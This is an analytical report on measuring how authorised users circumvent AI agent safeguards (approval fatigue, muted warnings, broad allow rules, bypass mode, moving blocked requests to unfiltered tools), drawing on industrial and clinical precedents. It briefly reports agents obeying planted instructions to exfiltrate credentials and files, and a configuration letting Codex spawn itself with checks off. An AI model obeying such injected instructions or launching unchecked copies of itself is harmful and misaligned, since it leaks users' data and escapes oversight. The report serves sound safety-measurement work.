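# Measuring how legitimate users bypass, mute and disable AI safeguards

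## What it means for a legitimate user to circumvent a safeguard

A safeguard is any feature meant to stop or limit harm from an AI system. Some safeguards require a person's approval before the system acts, some limit the files and networks it can reach, and some refuse or block requests. Attackers try to defeat all of these, and so do legitimate users, who are authorized to use the system and don't intend harm. Legitimate users bypass a safeguard because they find it slow or think it wrongly restricts them.

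A legitimate user, called an *operator* in this report, is a person or organisation entitled to use or run the system, as opposed to an attacker. AI companies often reserve the word for a business that builds a product on someone else's model, but here it also covers that business's staff and individual subscribers. *Circumvention* is an operator's act or habit that leaves a safeguard nominally in place but unable to do its job on some occasion. An act can count as circumvention without bad intent, a broken rule or resulting harm, even if the vendor supplied the control that the operator used.

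### How the four main safeguards work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a task and outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can last hundreds of rounds. An agent running on a developer's machine has the developer's privileges, so it can read or delete whatever the developer can.

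A permission prompt interrupts that loop before a call takes effect. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can reduce the number of prompts with allow rules, standing instructions that let the agent run a class of actions without asking. The protection depends entirely on the person who answers, and the prompt may give that person little information. Zhong and colleagues point to a prompt for running a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains if the user approves it.

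A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a command can reach, whatever the agent was trying to do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Inside the boundary, the agent can mostly work without asking. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. But files inside a sandbox stay exposed, and a sandbox can block legitimate work such as test suites and builds. When it does, many harnesses offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox.

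Trained refusals come from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests without relying on a separate component. Anthropic notes that defences of this kind shape only what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. Rewording a request can therefore get a different answer.

Here, a classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI model that sorts requests, answers or proposed actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that flags biology requests to Claude Fable 5. The system hands flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. This handoff is called a fallback, and the user can see it happen. Anthropic deliberately set the boundary with a safety margin, so the classifier also flags some requests that are very likely harmless. Refusing, blocking or downgrading a harmless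 request is called an over-refusal.

Classifiers now also handle permission requests in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for individual and team subscriptions from August 2026. This mode spares users most prompts, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little transparency or control.

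### Five forms in one working week

Legitimate users circumvent safeguards in five ways: approving actions without reading them, muting warnings, exempting a class of actions, turning a safeguard off, and switching to a less protected tool. A hypothetical developer, Hanne, will serve as the example for all five. She is conscientious but behind schedule, and she maintains software that diagnostic laboratories use to send results to hospitals. Her employer gives her a coding agent that starts in manual mode with a sandbox, and a chat assistant with a biology classifier.

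On Monday an agent asks Hanne for permission 70 times. She reads the first dozen prompts closely, and all of them are harmless. By mid-afternoon she approves each prompt as soon as it appears, and the log records 70 human approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this process approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. The approvals don't show whether someone has stopped paying attention, because a careful reader would also approve nearly every harmless command. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code is consistent with either kind of user.

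On Tuesday, the agent warns Hanne each time it starts that a component of the sandbox is missing from her machine. (Codex shows a warning of this kind on Linux.) Her lapse is to hide the notification panel, which takes one click. Unlike a safeguard that is switched off, a muted one still detects the problem, but its warning no longer reaches anyone who could act on it. Vendors also mute some warnings themselves. Claude Code shows its warning about running without permission checks once, saves the user's acceptance and, according to Anthropic, does not show the dialog again.

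A user tires of approving the same Python test, which has to run outside the sandbox to reach a database, so she tells the agent to allow every command that begins with "python". Because Python can run almost anything, the rule also lets the agent delete or upload files without her approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found this rule among a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic. They also found one settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex run with its checks off. Claude Code suspends such rules when a user enters auto mode because, Anthropic explains, the classifier would otherwise never see the commands most capable of causing damage.

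On Thursday Hanne wants the agent to work through the night, and a permission prompt at 11 p.m. would leave it idle until morning. She starts it in bypass mode, in which it acts without permission prompts or any substitute check. It runs on her own laptop, with network access and a customer's database password in a file. A few hard stops may remain even in this mode. Claude Code, for example, still asks before deleting the user's home directory. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the equivalent choice in Codex comes from the same frustration, because frequent stops often make long background sessions impossible. The scope of this choice depends on the product. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes one setting for the code editor VS Code that removes confirmation prompts in every workspace, and recommends a narrower one that lasts for a single session.

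On Friday, Hanne asks the chat assistant for realistic test records for a toxicology panel. The classifier flags the request, and the fallback model gives a thin answer. She then pastes the request into a free chatbot that has no such classifier, using a personal account, so her employer's dashboard shows only the one blocked request. This circumvents the safeguard, whereas accepting the fallback model's answer would not have, because the handover is part of how the safeguard is meant to work. Rewording a blocked request belongs with this form of circumvention, since it starts from the same block, but only some rewording counts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* itself suggests that users edit a message and retry. Rewording is circumvention if the user removes the telling detail and keeps the same purpose, but not if she adds missing context that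 gives the classifier a better request to assess.

By Friday evening, Hanne has lost no files and leaked no passwords, and her employer's security register still lists every safeguard as installed.

### Which cases count

A jailbreak is an attempt, usually through wording, to get a model past its safeguards. An attacker's jailbreak does not count as circumvention here, even if the attacker has a paid account, because a subscription does not entitle anyone to build a weapon. Attackers' jailbreaks and operators' circumvention also need different measurements, because an attacker needs only one success and will keep trying, while the damage from operators depends on how often they circumvent safeguards in ordinary ways.

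A provider's logs record what users type but not why, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same sentence. Anthropic puts malicious and careless users into a single category, user misuse. This makes sense for designing a sandbox, which should hold against both, but less sense for tracking erosion, since an irritating prompt from a safeguard will change tired employees' habits but not attackers' plans. Some events involve both malice and carelessness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like a colleague's request. In 25 repeat runs of the prompt, the agent sent out the credentials 24 times. Most security teams would classify this as phishing, which seems right because the attacker wrote the instructions, but someone studying careless pasting could fairly include it too.

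An administrator's documented change of setting does not count as circumvention either. It changes which safeguards exist, and the documentation matches the safeguards in place. Under Microsoft's *Limited access* policy for its Azure cloud service, eligible customers can request approval to modify a model's guardrails. An older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, lists an "annotate only" option that labels harmful content but no longer blocks it. This has nearly the same effect as Hanne's hidden panel, but someone requested the change, someone with authority approved it, and a record exists. Administrators can also tighten settings. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a way for them to stop users from skipping permission prompts, and *Running Codex safely* shows OpenAI's own managed configuration,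 which requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox.

The people a filter protected lose the same protection whether or not anyone documented the change. This is a reason to subtract documented changes from any estimate of how much protection remains, even though they don't count as circumventions. To count as documented, a change needs a record that names the safeguard, the people and systems it covers, and who is responsible for it. A manager telling a team to "do whatever you need" does not meet this requirement.

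The hardest case to classify is the developer who turns prompts off inside an isolated container, a walled-off environment with its own files. Anthropic reserves bypass mode for containers and virtual machines without internet access, and supplies a ready-made container so that the agent can run unattended. If the isolation holds, a hard boundary replaces the prompt, so the case does not count as circumvention. Auto mode does not count either, because another check replaces the person's.

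But isolation comes in degrees. If the container holds live passwords or has open internet access, turning off the prompts counts as circumvention. Reviewers will disagree about cases in between, such as a container that can reach only a short list of approved addresses. Even that restriction doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led an agent in a sealed virtual machine to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through an approved address, Anthropic's own. In a log that records only the permission mode, this developer's session also looks the same as Hanne's on Thursday night, so anyone counting bypass sessions has to record the conditions in which each one ran.

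### Why a tested safeguard can fail in use

*Agent-Based Modeling of User Circumvention of Security*, by Kothari, Blythe and colleagues, observes that designers of computer security tend to picture users who follow the textbook, while fieldwork keeps finding well-intentioned users who don't. Pre-release tests of AI safeguards can easily rest on the same assumption. They often measure how well a safeguard works while it is running. For example, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's automatic reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. That figure is useful, but it doesn't apply to a session in which the user has switched the reviewer off.

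A safeguard can also weaken while it stays on and the model stays the same. Anthropic asked paid testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so the percentages may differ for people protecting their own machines. The decline matters more than either percentage because an evaluation that shows each reviewer only a few prompts would miss it. Allow rules can accumulate in a similar way. Hanne's Python rule, for example, will still be there long after she has forgotten the test.

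Collections of incidents show that such failures happen and how, but not how often. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by, with some overlap. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and ended well, because people rarely report those. The collection holds 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the gap could reflect the number of users, the kind of work or users' willingness to report problems. Similarly, if the total doubled next year, the cause could be worse protection or more usage.

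Hanne's week would add nothing to that collection, but it contains five kinds of event worth counting. To turn these counts into rates, we need the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the safeguard should have acted. Truly dangerous occasions are rare and often go unrecognised, so in practice most denominators are proxies for that number.

| Form | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approving unread | Harmless test prompts, made to look dangerous, that the user approves | All such test prompts shown |
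| Muting warnings | Warnings that reach nobody | All warnings the safeguard raises |
| Exempting a class of actions | Actions that skip a check because of an allow rule | All actions that would otherwise face the check |
| Switching off | Sessions with the safeguard off and nothing in its place | All sessions |
| Leaving | Blocked requests that the user takes to a less protected tool | All blocked requests |

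An employer can fill in most of this table from its own logs, but the first row needs planted tests. The last row is the hardest because the data for its numerator is in personal accounts like Hanne's, for which the employer has no logs.

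## How other industries count bypassed safeguards

Factory workers bridge the switches on machine guards, doctors dismiss drug warnings, and drivers turn off lane-keeping assistance. Accident insurers, hospital researchers, plant engineers and browser makers measured such behaviour before AI agents existed. Each group had to decide what to count and what to divide it by, and some choices work better than others.

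### Machine guards: expert estimates and inspected cases

The best-known figure comes from Germany, where statutory accident insurers inspect the firms they cover. The insurers' accident statistics had no code for a bypassed guard, so nobody knew how common bypassing was. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate this for metalworking firms.

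The team could not count every machine, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. It collected 940 short questionnaires instead, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. Respondents estimated what percentage of protective devices were constantly defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. The averages were 14.1% and 22.7%, according to the appendix published by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers. These add up to the "just under 37%" that people still quote.

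The 37% is therefore an average of opinions, not a count of devices. Opinions on temporary defeats varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate itself. Inspectors' answers added up to 38% and those of safety specialists, who mostly work inside the firms, to 32%. Later publications left out these qualifications. A press release on the DGUV website applied the figure to machines instead of protective devices and put "at least" in front of it. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) called the figure proven.

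In the other half of the project, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on a routine visit or someone at the firm pointed one out. The resulting 202 cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody recorded the intact devices, and they probably over-represent tampering that is easy to see. According to DGUV's full report, defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool. Where workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or for setting up, roughly 30 to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do that work with the guard in place.

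In 69% of these cases, workers who had defeated a device for one kind of task left it defeated when the machine went back to automatic operation. Workers rated the danger 2.5 on average on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it 4.2. According to the report, workers who use a defeated machine every day without an accident come to believe it is safe. If that is right, AI users who are asked to rate the risk of their own shortcuts will rate it too low, especially those who have taken the shortcuts longest.

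DGUV's research institute ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier question was about protective devices and the later one was about machines, and a machine with six guards counts as defeated if one of them is. The later survey also covered many more industries. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the original group, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57%) believed that defeating had become less common over ten years. They may be right, but comparing 37% with 27.2% can't confirm it.

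In the same survey, respondents who said their managers tolerated defeated safeguards estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% among other respondents. They also reported past accidents from defeated safeguards about twice as often (36.8% against 17.9%). Each respondent both described the managers' attitude and estimated the share of machines, so a low opinion of the firm could have biased both answers in the same direction.

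### Scoring the incentive to defeat a guard

Because counting was hard, the German institute also developed a way to assess a guard before anyone defeats it. The method is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens its guard. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat interlocks and an annex on that motivation.

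For each protective device, the assessor lists every task people do on the machine. Someone who knows the machine then answers two questions about each task: is it allowed in the operating mode in question, and can people do it without defeating the device? If either answer is no, the incentive is high and the assessor moves to the next task. If both answers are yes, the person imagines the device gone and rates each possible benefit as none (0), slight (+) or substantial (++). The table in *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from the safety-switch maker Pilz, lists eleven benefits, including speed, convenience, better visibility and fewer interruptions. If any benefit is rated slight or substantial, the incentive is "present"; otherwise it is low.

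For example, a hypothetical lathe has an interlocked door that stops the spindle when someone opens it, and has no setup mode.

| Task on the lathe | Allowed in this mode? | Possible with the interlock working? | Benefit of defeating it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining a batch | Yes | Yes | None (0) | Low |
| Changing a workpiece | Yes | Yes | Slightly faster (+) | Present |
| Setting up a new tool | Yes | No, the setter must watch it move up close | Not rated | High |

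The interlock's overall rating is the worst it receives for any task, so here it is high. DGUV rules out averaging across tasks because a worker who defeats a device for one task may not restore it for the next. On this lathe, a setter who bridges the switch on Monday morning may leave the door unprotected for the whole week's machining. The remedy is to let the setter work with protection in place, for example by adding a mode that runs the spindle slowly while the setter holds down an enabling switch. The assessor would then rate that task again.

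The same procedure works for a permission prompt. Suppose that Hanne, the developer from the earlier example, assesses the prompts her coding agent shows in manual mode, and that her employer allows all three tasks below.

| Task for the agent | Allowed in this mode? | Possible with prompts on? | Benefit of removing the prompts | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an update to hospitals | Yes | Yes | None, she would check it anyway (0) | Low |
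| Running the Python tests | Yes | Yes | Faster (+), far fewer interruptions (++) | Present |
| Working through the night | Yes | No, the agent would wait until morning | Not rated | High |

The prompts therefore get a high rating, although they suit releases well. An assessor who looked only at releases would have passed them. Hanne should do the rating, because the security team doesn't sit through the prompts. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* supports this choice. The researchers tested a longer version of the method, with 72 possible incentives, in several companies. They concluded that ratings by safety staff alone would be subjective, because those staff don't operate the machines. Ratings also varied by activity. On one wrapping machine, the same light curtain was rated "high" for wrapping bags and "moderate" for cleaning.

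The method identifies reasons to defeat a safeguard but can't predict how many people will act on them. DGUV acknowledges this and says the outcome also depends on how frustrated individuals are and what the company tolerates. The scale is also coarse, since "present" covers both a door that delays the worker by two seconds and a prompt that interrupts Hanne forty times a day. Employers can use high ratings to decide where to start counting bypasses.

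### Drug alerts: judging whether the override was right

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may show an alert about an allergy, a drug interaction or the dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

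Many of these overrides are good medical decisions. The software may warn about a combination that the patient has taken for years without trouble, or about a risk that the doctor already plans to monitor with blood tests. Obeying the alert could deprive the patient of a drug they need. A hospital that aimed only to lower its override rate could do so by pressing doctors to obey bad alerts. Researchers therefore also assess whether each override was appropriate.

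To judge this, they write criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and published evidence. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patient's chart and compare the stated reason with the criteria. Many studies also measure agreement between the reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Poly and colleagues found values between 0.79 and 0.97.

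Reviewers' judgments of whether overrides were appropriate can change what an override rate means. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescriptions from 2009 to 2011. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers found inappropriate.

| Alert type | Overridden | Appropriate share of overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
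|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, while most of the kidney overrides were mistakes. The hospital should fix the allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss good kidney alerts.

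The share of overrides judged appropriate has its own weaknesses as a measure. For drug interactions, it ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Differences in patients, alert software or reviewers' criteria could explain some of that range. A high kappa doesn't rule out differences in criteria between studies, because it shows only that reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way. The share also depends on whose overrides are sampled. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 interaction overrides appropriate, but all 496 came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. That sample is useful for finding problems, but it can't give a figure for all prescribers.

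Some alerts should never have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one, meant for hospital admissions, that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record. Doctors are right to override such an alert, but each override still raises the override rate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that false alarms can also turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors dismiss the alerts that matter. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) evaluated whether the alerts' content was appropriate and whether the alerts were relevant to the patient, which separates faults in the software from faults in the doctor's response.

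### What a raw override rate hides

A rate pooled across several safeguards may not describe any of them. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's software sorted problem prescriptions into three levels. It intercepted 96.9% of those at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The pooled rate for all 123,914 is 33%. If the hospital moved a batch of alerts from warning to reminder, the pooled rate would fall even if doctors responded to each level as before.

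Differences between groups of users can also mislead. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Overrides ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, but this may be because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these painkillers, rather than because of carelessness. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and, by subtraction, only about 4% for everyone else. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so these doctors did not steadily become more likely to ignore the alert.

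The opposite error is to count an override as acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors accepted an alert, dropped the order, and then entered the same order again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log that stopped at the first response would have recorded these cases as successes. The same error can occur with an AI system's refusals if the log ends when the user closes the conversation.

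Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the drug before giving it, so that a computer can check that they match. In 2008, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how nurses got around this check. They used direct observation, interviews, a hospital's own analysis of how the process might fail, and logs of overridden scans, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011). The logs showed that nurses had overridden alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

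The logs showed only part of the problem. The team found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* gives two examples from their work: nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, and carried several patients' already scanned drugs on one cart. When a nurse scans a copied barcode, the computer records a correct check even if the nurse is in the wrong room. Many causes were practical, such as missing or unreadable barcodes, or having to wake a patient to reach a wristband.

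Someone has to watch people work to catch workarounds like these. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes a study that did this in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The researchers used disguised observation, so the nurses didn't know what was being recorded, and counted the occasions on which a nurse gave a drug using at least one workaround. Their denominator was every occasion observed, so they could count workarounds that raised no alert. Like the barcode on the cart, Hanne's unread approvals leave a clean record.

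### Process plants: alarm load and the bypass register

Refineries and chemical plants have a problem similar to approval fatigue. One control-room operator may be responsible for thousands of possible alarms, and operators who receive too many will start to silence them. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard, therefore measures the alarm load on each operator. About 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. Averages can hide bursts, so engineers also count the ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms and aim to keep them below about 1% of all ten-minute periods.

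The standard allows operators to suppress alarms, but only by approved methods, such as "shelving" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. The target for alarms suppressed in any other way is zero. A target of zero for all suppression would be less useful, because it would push operators with a faulty sensor towards methods that nobody records.

Industrial plants control bypasses of their automatic shutdown systems more strictly. A safety function might close a valve when the pressure gets too high, and technicians sometimes have to bypass it to test a sensor. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, a bypass needs authorisation, other measures to make up for the lost protection, and an entry in a log. A useful log records which function is bypassed, why, who approved it, what protects the plant in the meantime, when the bypass began and when it must end, so overdue bypasses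 are easy to spot.

Start and end times also let engineers calculate how much protection a bypass removes. Suppose a shutdown function fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed, and technicians bypass it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If nothing else protects the plant during the bypass, and dangerous pressure is equally likely at any time, the chance of failure is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. That is double the chance without the bypass. One long bypass can add more risk than twenty short ones, even though a count of bypasses would rank the twenty as worse.

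An employer with AI agents could find undocumented changes by checking the agents' logs for sessions in bypass mode that have no entry in such a register.

### Browser warnings and cars: watching what people do

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often people clicked past security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. They used telemetry (usage data that a browser sends to its maker) on more than 25 million warnings, and divided the number clicked through by the number shown. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which often result from a harmless configuration error, the rates were 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

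The low figures for malicious software were good news, because many researchers then assumed that users ignored every warning. The gap between the browsers for certificate warnings may be partly because Firefox could permanently remember a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Someone who visited a trusted but misconfigured site every day could add a click-through each day in Chrome but only one in total in Firefox. Allow rules in coding agents affect approval rates in the same way. Each new rule removes prompts that the user would have approved, so the approval rate among the remaining prompts can fall while the agent does more without any check.

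The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, sent observers to dealership service departments to see which safety systems owners had left on. Among vehicles fitted with each system, lane maintenance, which warns or steers when a car drifts, was on in 51%, and front crash prevention was on in 93%. Because the observers checked the cars directly, these figures don't depend on owners' memory or honesty. The difference suggests that most owners objected to the system that interrupted them most often rather than to safety technology in general. But the observers saw each car only once, so they couldn't tell when its owner had turned a system off.

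The institute's later studies, from 2024, followed volunteers over time as they drove cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. The cars reminded inattentive drivers to pay attention, and the reminders became more urgent if the drivers didn't respond. Drivers learned to respond in time to stop the reminders from escalating, and many went back to other activities in between. Counting only the urgent reminders would have shown an improvement. Response times could be misleading in the same way if users learn how long to pause before approving a prompt.

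### What carries over to AI

The bypass register would need few changes to cover AI agents. Its fields apply to an agent, a permission mode is either on or off, and the software can record when the mode changed. Engineers would have to add a field for the conditions of each session, such as its network access. The car observers' method also works, and takes less effort than in a car park, because a company can check the settings on every managed machine each day and record how long each setting lasts.

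Expert estimates work poorly for AI safeguards, partly because bypasses are harder to see. A German inspector can spot a bridged switch while walking through a workshop, but a colleague walking past Hanne's desk can't see her allow rules. Estimates also go out of date faster. DGUV describes buying a machine as a decision for perhaps 20 or 30 years, whereas Claude Code's default permission mode changed for many subscribers in August 2026. Two surveys a year apart could therefore cover different safeguards under the same name.

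Methods that depend on a fixed list of tasks are the hardest to apply to AI because its tasks vary so much. The nine tasks in the table on Pilz's poster cover most of what people do at a machine tool. But a coding agent may fix a typo and move a customer database on the same day, and next month's tasks may not exist yet. An incentive assessment is still worth doing for recurring work, such as test runs and overnight jobs, but a low rating doesn't apply to tasks that nobody listed. Assessors should repeat the assessment when the product changes or when people start to use it for something new.

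The same difficulty is greater in reviews of appropriateness. A pharmacist can apply one set of criteria to thousands of alerts about the same two drugs, but identical prompts to run a Python script can cover very different code, so a reviewer has to read each script and know what the user wanted. This is slow, and reviewers may agree less often than the pharmacists did. It would be sensible to start with a few common types of prompt, measure agreement, and extend the review only if kappa stays high.

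The idea of an alarm limit applies to AI permission prompts, but the existing numbers do not. The number of prompts per person per hour is easy to count, and a steep rise is a warning in itself. But the limit of about 300 alarms a day comes from control rooms, where operators know their alarms and have practised the response. A permission prompt may take anywhere from a second to twenty minutes to judge, so 300 a day may not be manageable.

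A changing mix of tasks can also change the overall bypass rate, even when developers' behavior within each type of task stays the same. Suppose developers use bypass mode in half of their overnight sessions and 5% of their daytime sessions. If overnight work grows from 10% to 30% of all sessions, the overall bypass rate rises from 9.5% to 18.5%, although developers are no more willing to switch off the prompts than before. The increase in unprotected sessions matters, but a campaign to make developers more careful would not address its cause. Separate rates for overnight and daytime work, like the hospital's separate rates for each alert level, would show that the growth in overnight jobs caused the increase.

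## Testing whether people still read permission prompts

A coding agent's logs record every approval, so the approval rate is usually the first figure available to anyone who suspects that people have stopped reading permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Neither figure can show whether people read what they approved. A seeded test can give much better evidence. The tester makes a harmless item look dangerous, plants it in normal work and records whether the person stops it. The share of these items that people stop is their detection rate.

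### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only that prompt would approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything without reading it. Real users also reject harmless prompts, for example because the agent has misunderstood the task, and these rejections hide the difference. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, including one dangerous one.

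| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only the dangerous prompt | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Stops the dangerous prompt and 29 unwanted ones | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Stops 30 unwanted prompts and misses the dangerous one | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The last two reviewers both match Anthropic's August figure, although one stops every dangerous prompt and the other stops none. If a share *p* of prompts is dangerous, and a reviewer stops a share *d* of the dangerous prompts and *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is 0.001, a fall in *d* from 1 to 0 raises the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A slightly more competent agent could easily raise it by more, because its users would have less to object to.

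For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% isn't good evidence that people became less careful between March and August. The rejection rate fell by more than half, but better models would also lower it by producing fewer unwanted commands. Neither article gives the period covered or the kinds of prompt Anthropic counted. The people who answer prompts have also changed since then. Auto mode is now the default, so most prompts will reach people who chose manual mode or whose employer chose it for them. If those people are more cautious than average, the approval rate could fall without anyone reading more closely.

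Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that many users do read what the agent shows them when they have an opinion about it. But they shouldn't necessarily reject permission prompts at the same rate, because a user may reject a plan several times while working out what they want, whereas most permission prompts are for a routine step in work the user has already requested.

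### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured detection directly in the experiment that used the swapped prompts described earlier. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which recorded whether each tester approved the one dangerous command they saw. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

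The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped. Both stopped 137 commands, and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
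|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because the testers missed so much, and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, rather than 6.

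This calculation assumes that adding a classifier wouldn't change how people respond to prompts. They might read less carefully, or they might read more carefully if the classifier handled most of the prompts for them. The order of the checks also matters. If users could overrule every block, and approved blocked commands as readily as these testers approved ordinary prompts, only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers stopped would stay blocked. Users would probably be more careful if they knew that a classifier had blocked a command, but this experiment didn't test that.

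The classifier's block rate also stayed flat however long the session lasted, while the testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5%.

### Fatigue, rarity and unreadable prompts

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for that decline. Each harmless prompt gives the user more reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and reading it takes time. Eventually the user responds to the appearance of the dialog box instead of its content. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners answer permission requests, quotes a developer who described this. The developer worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring".

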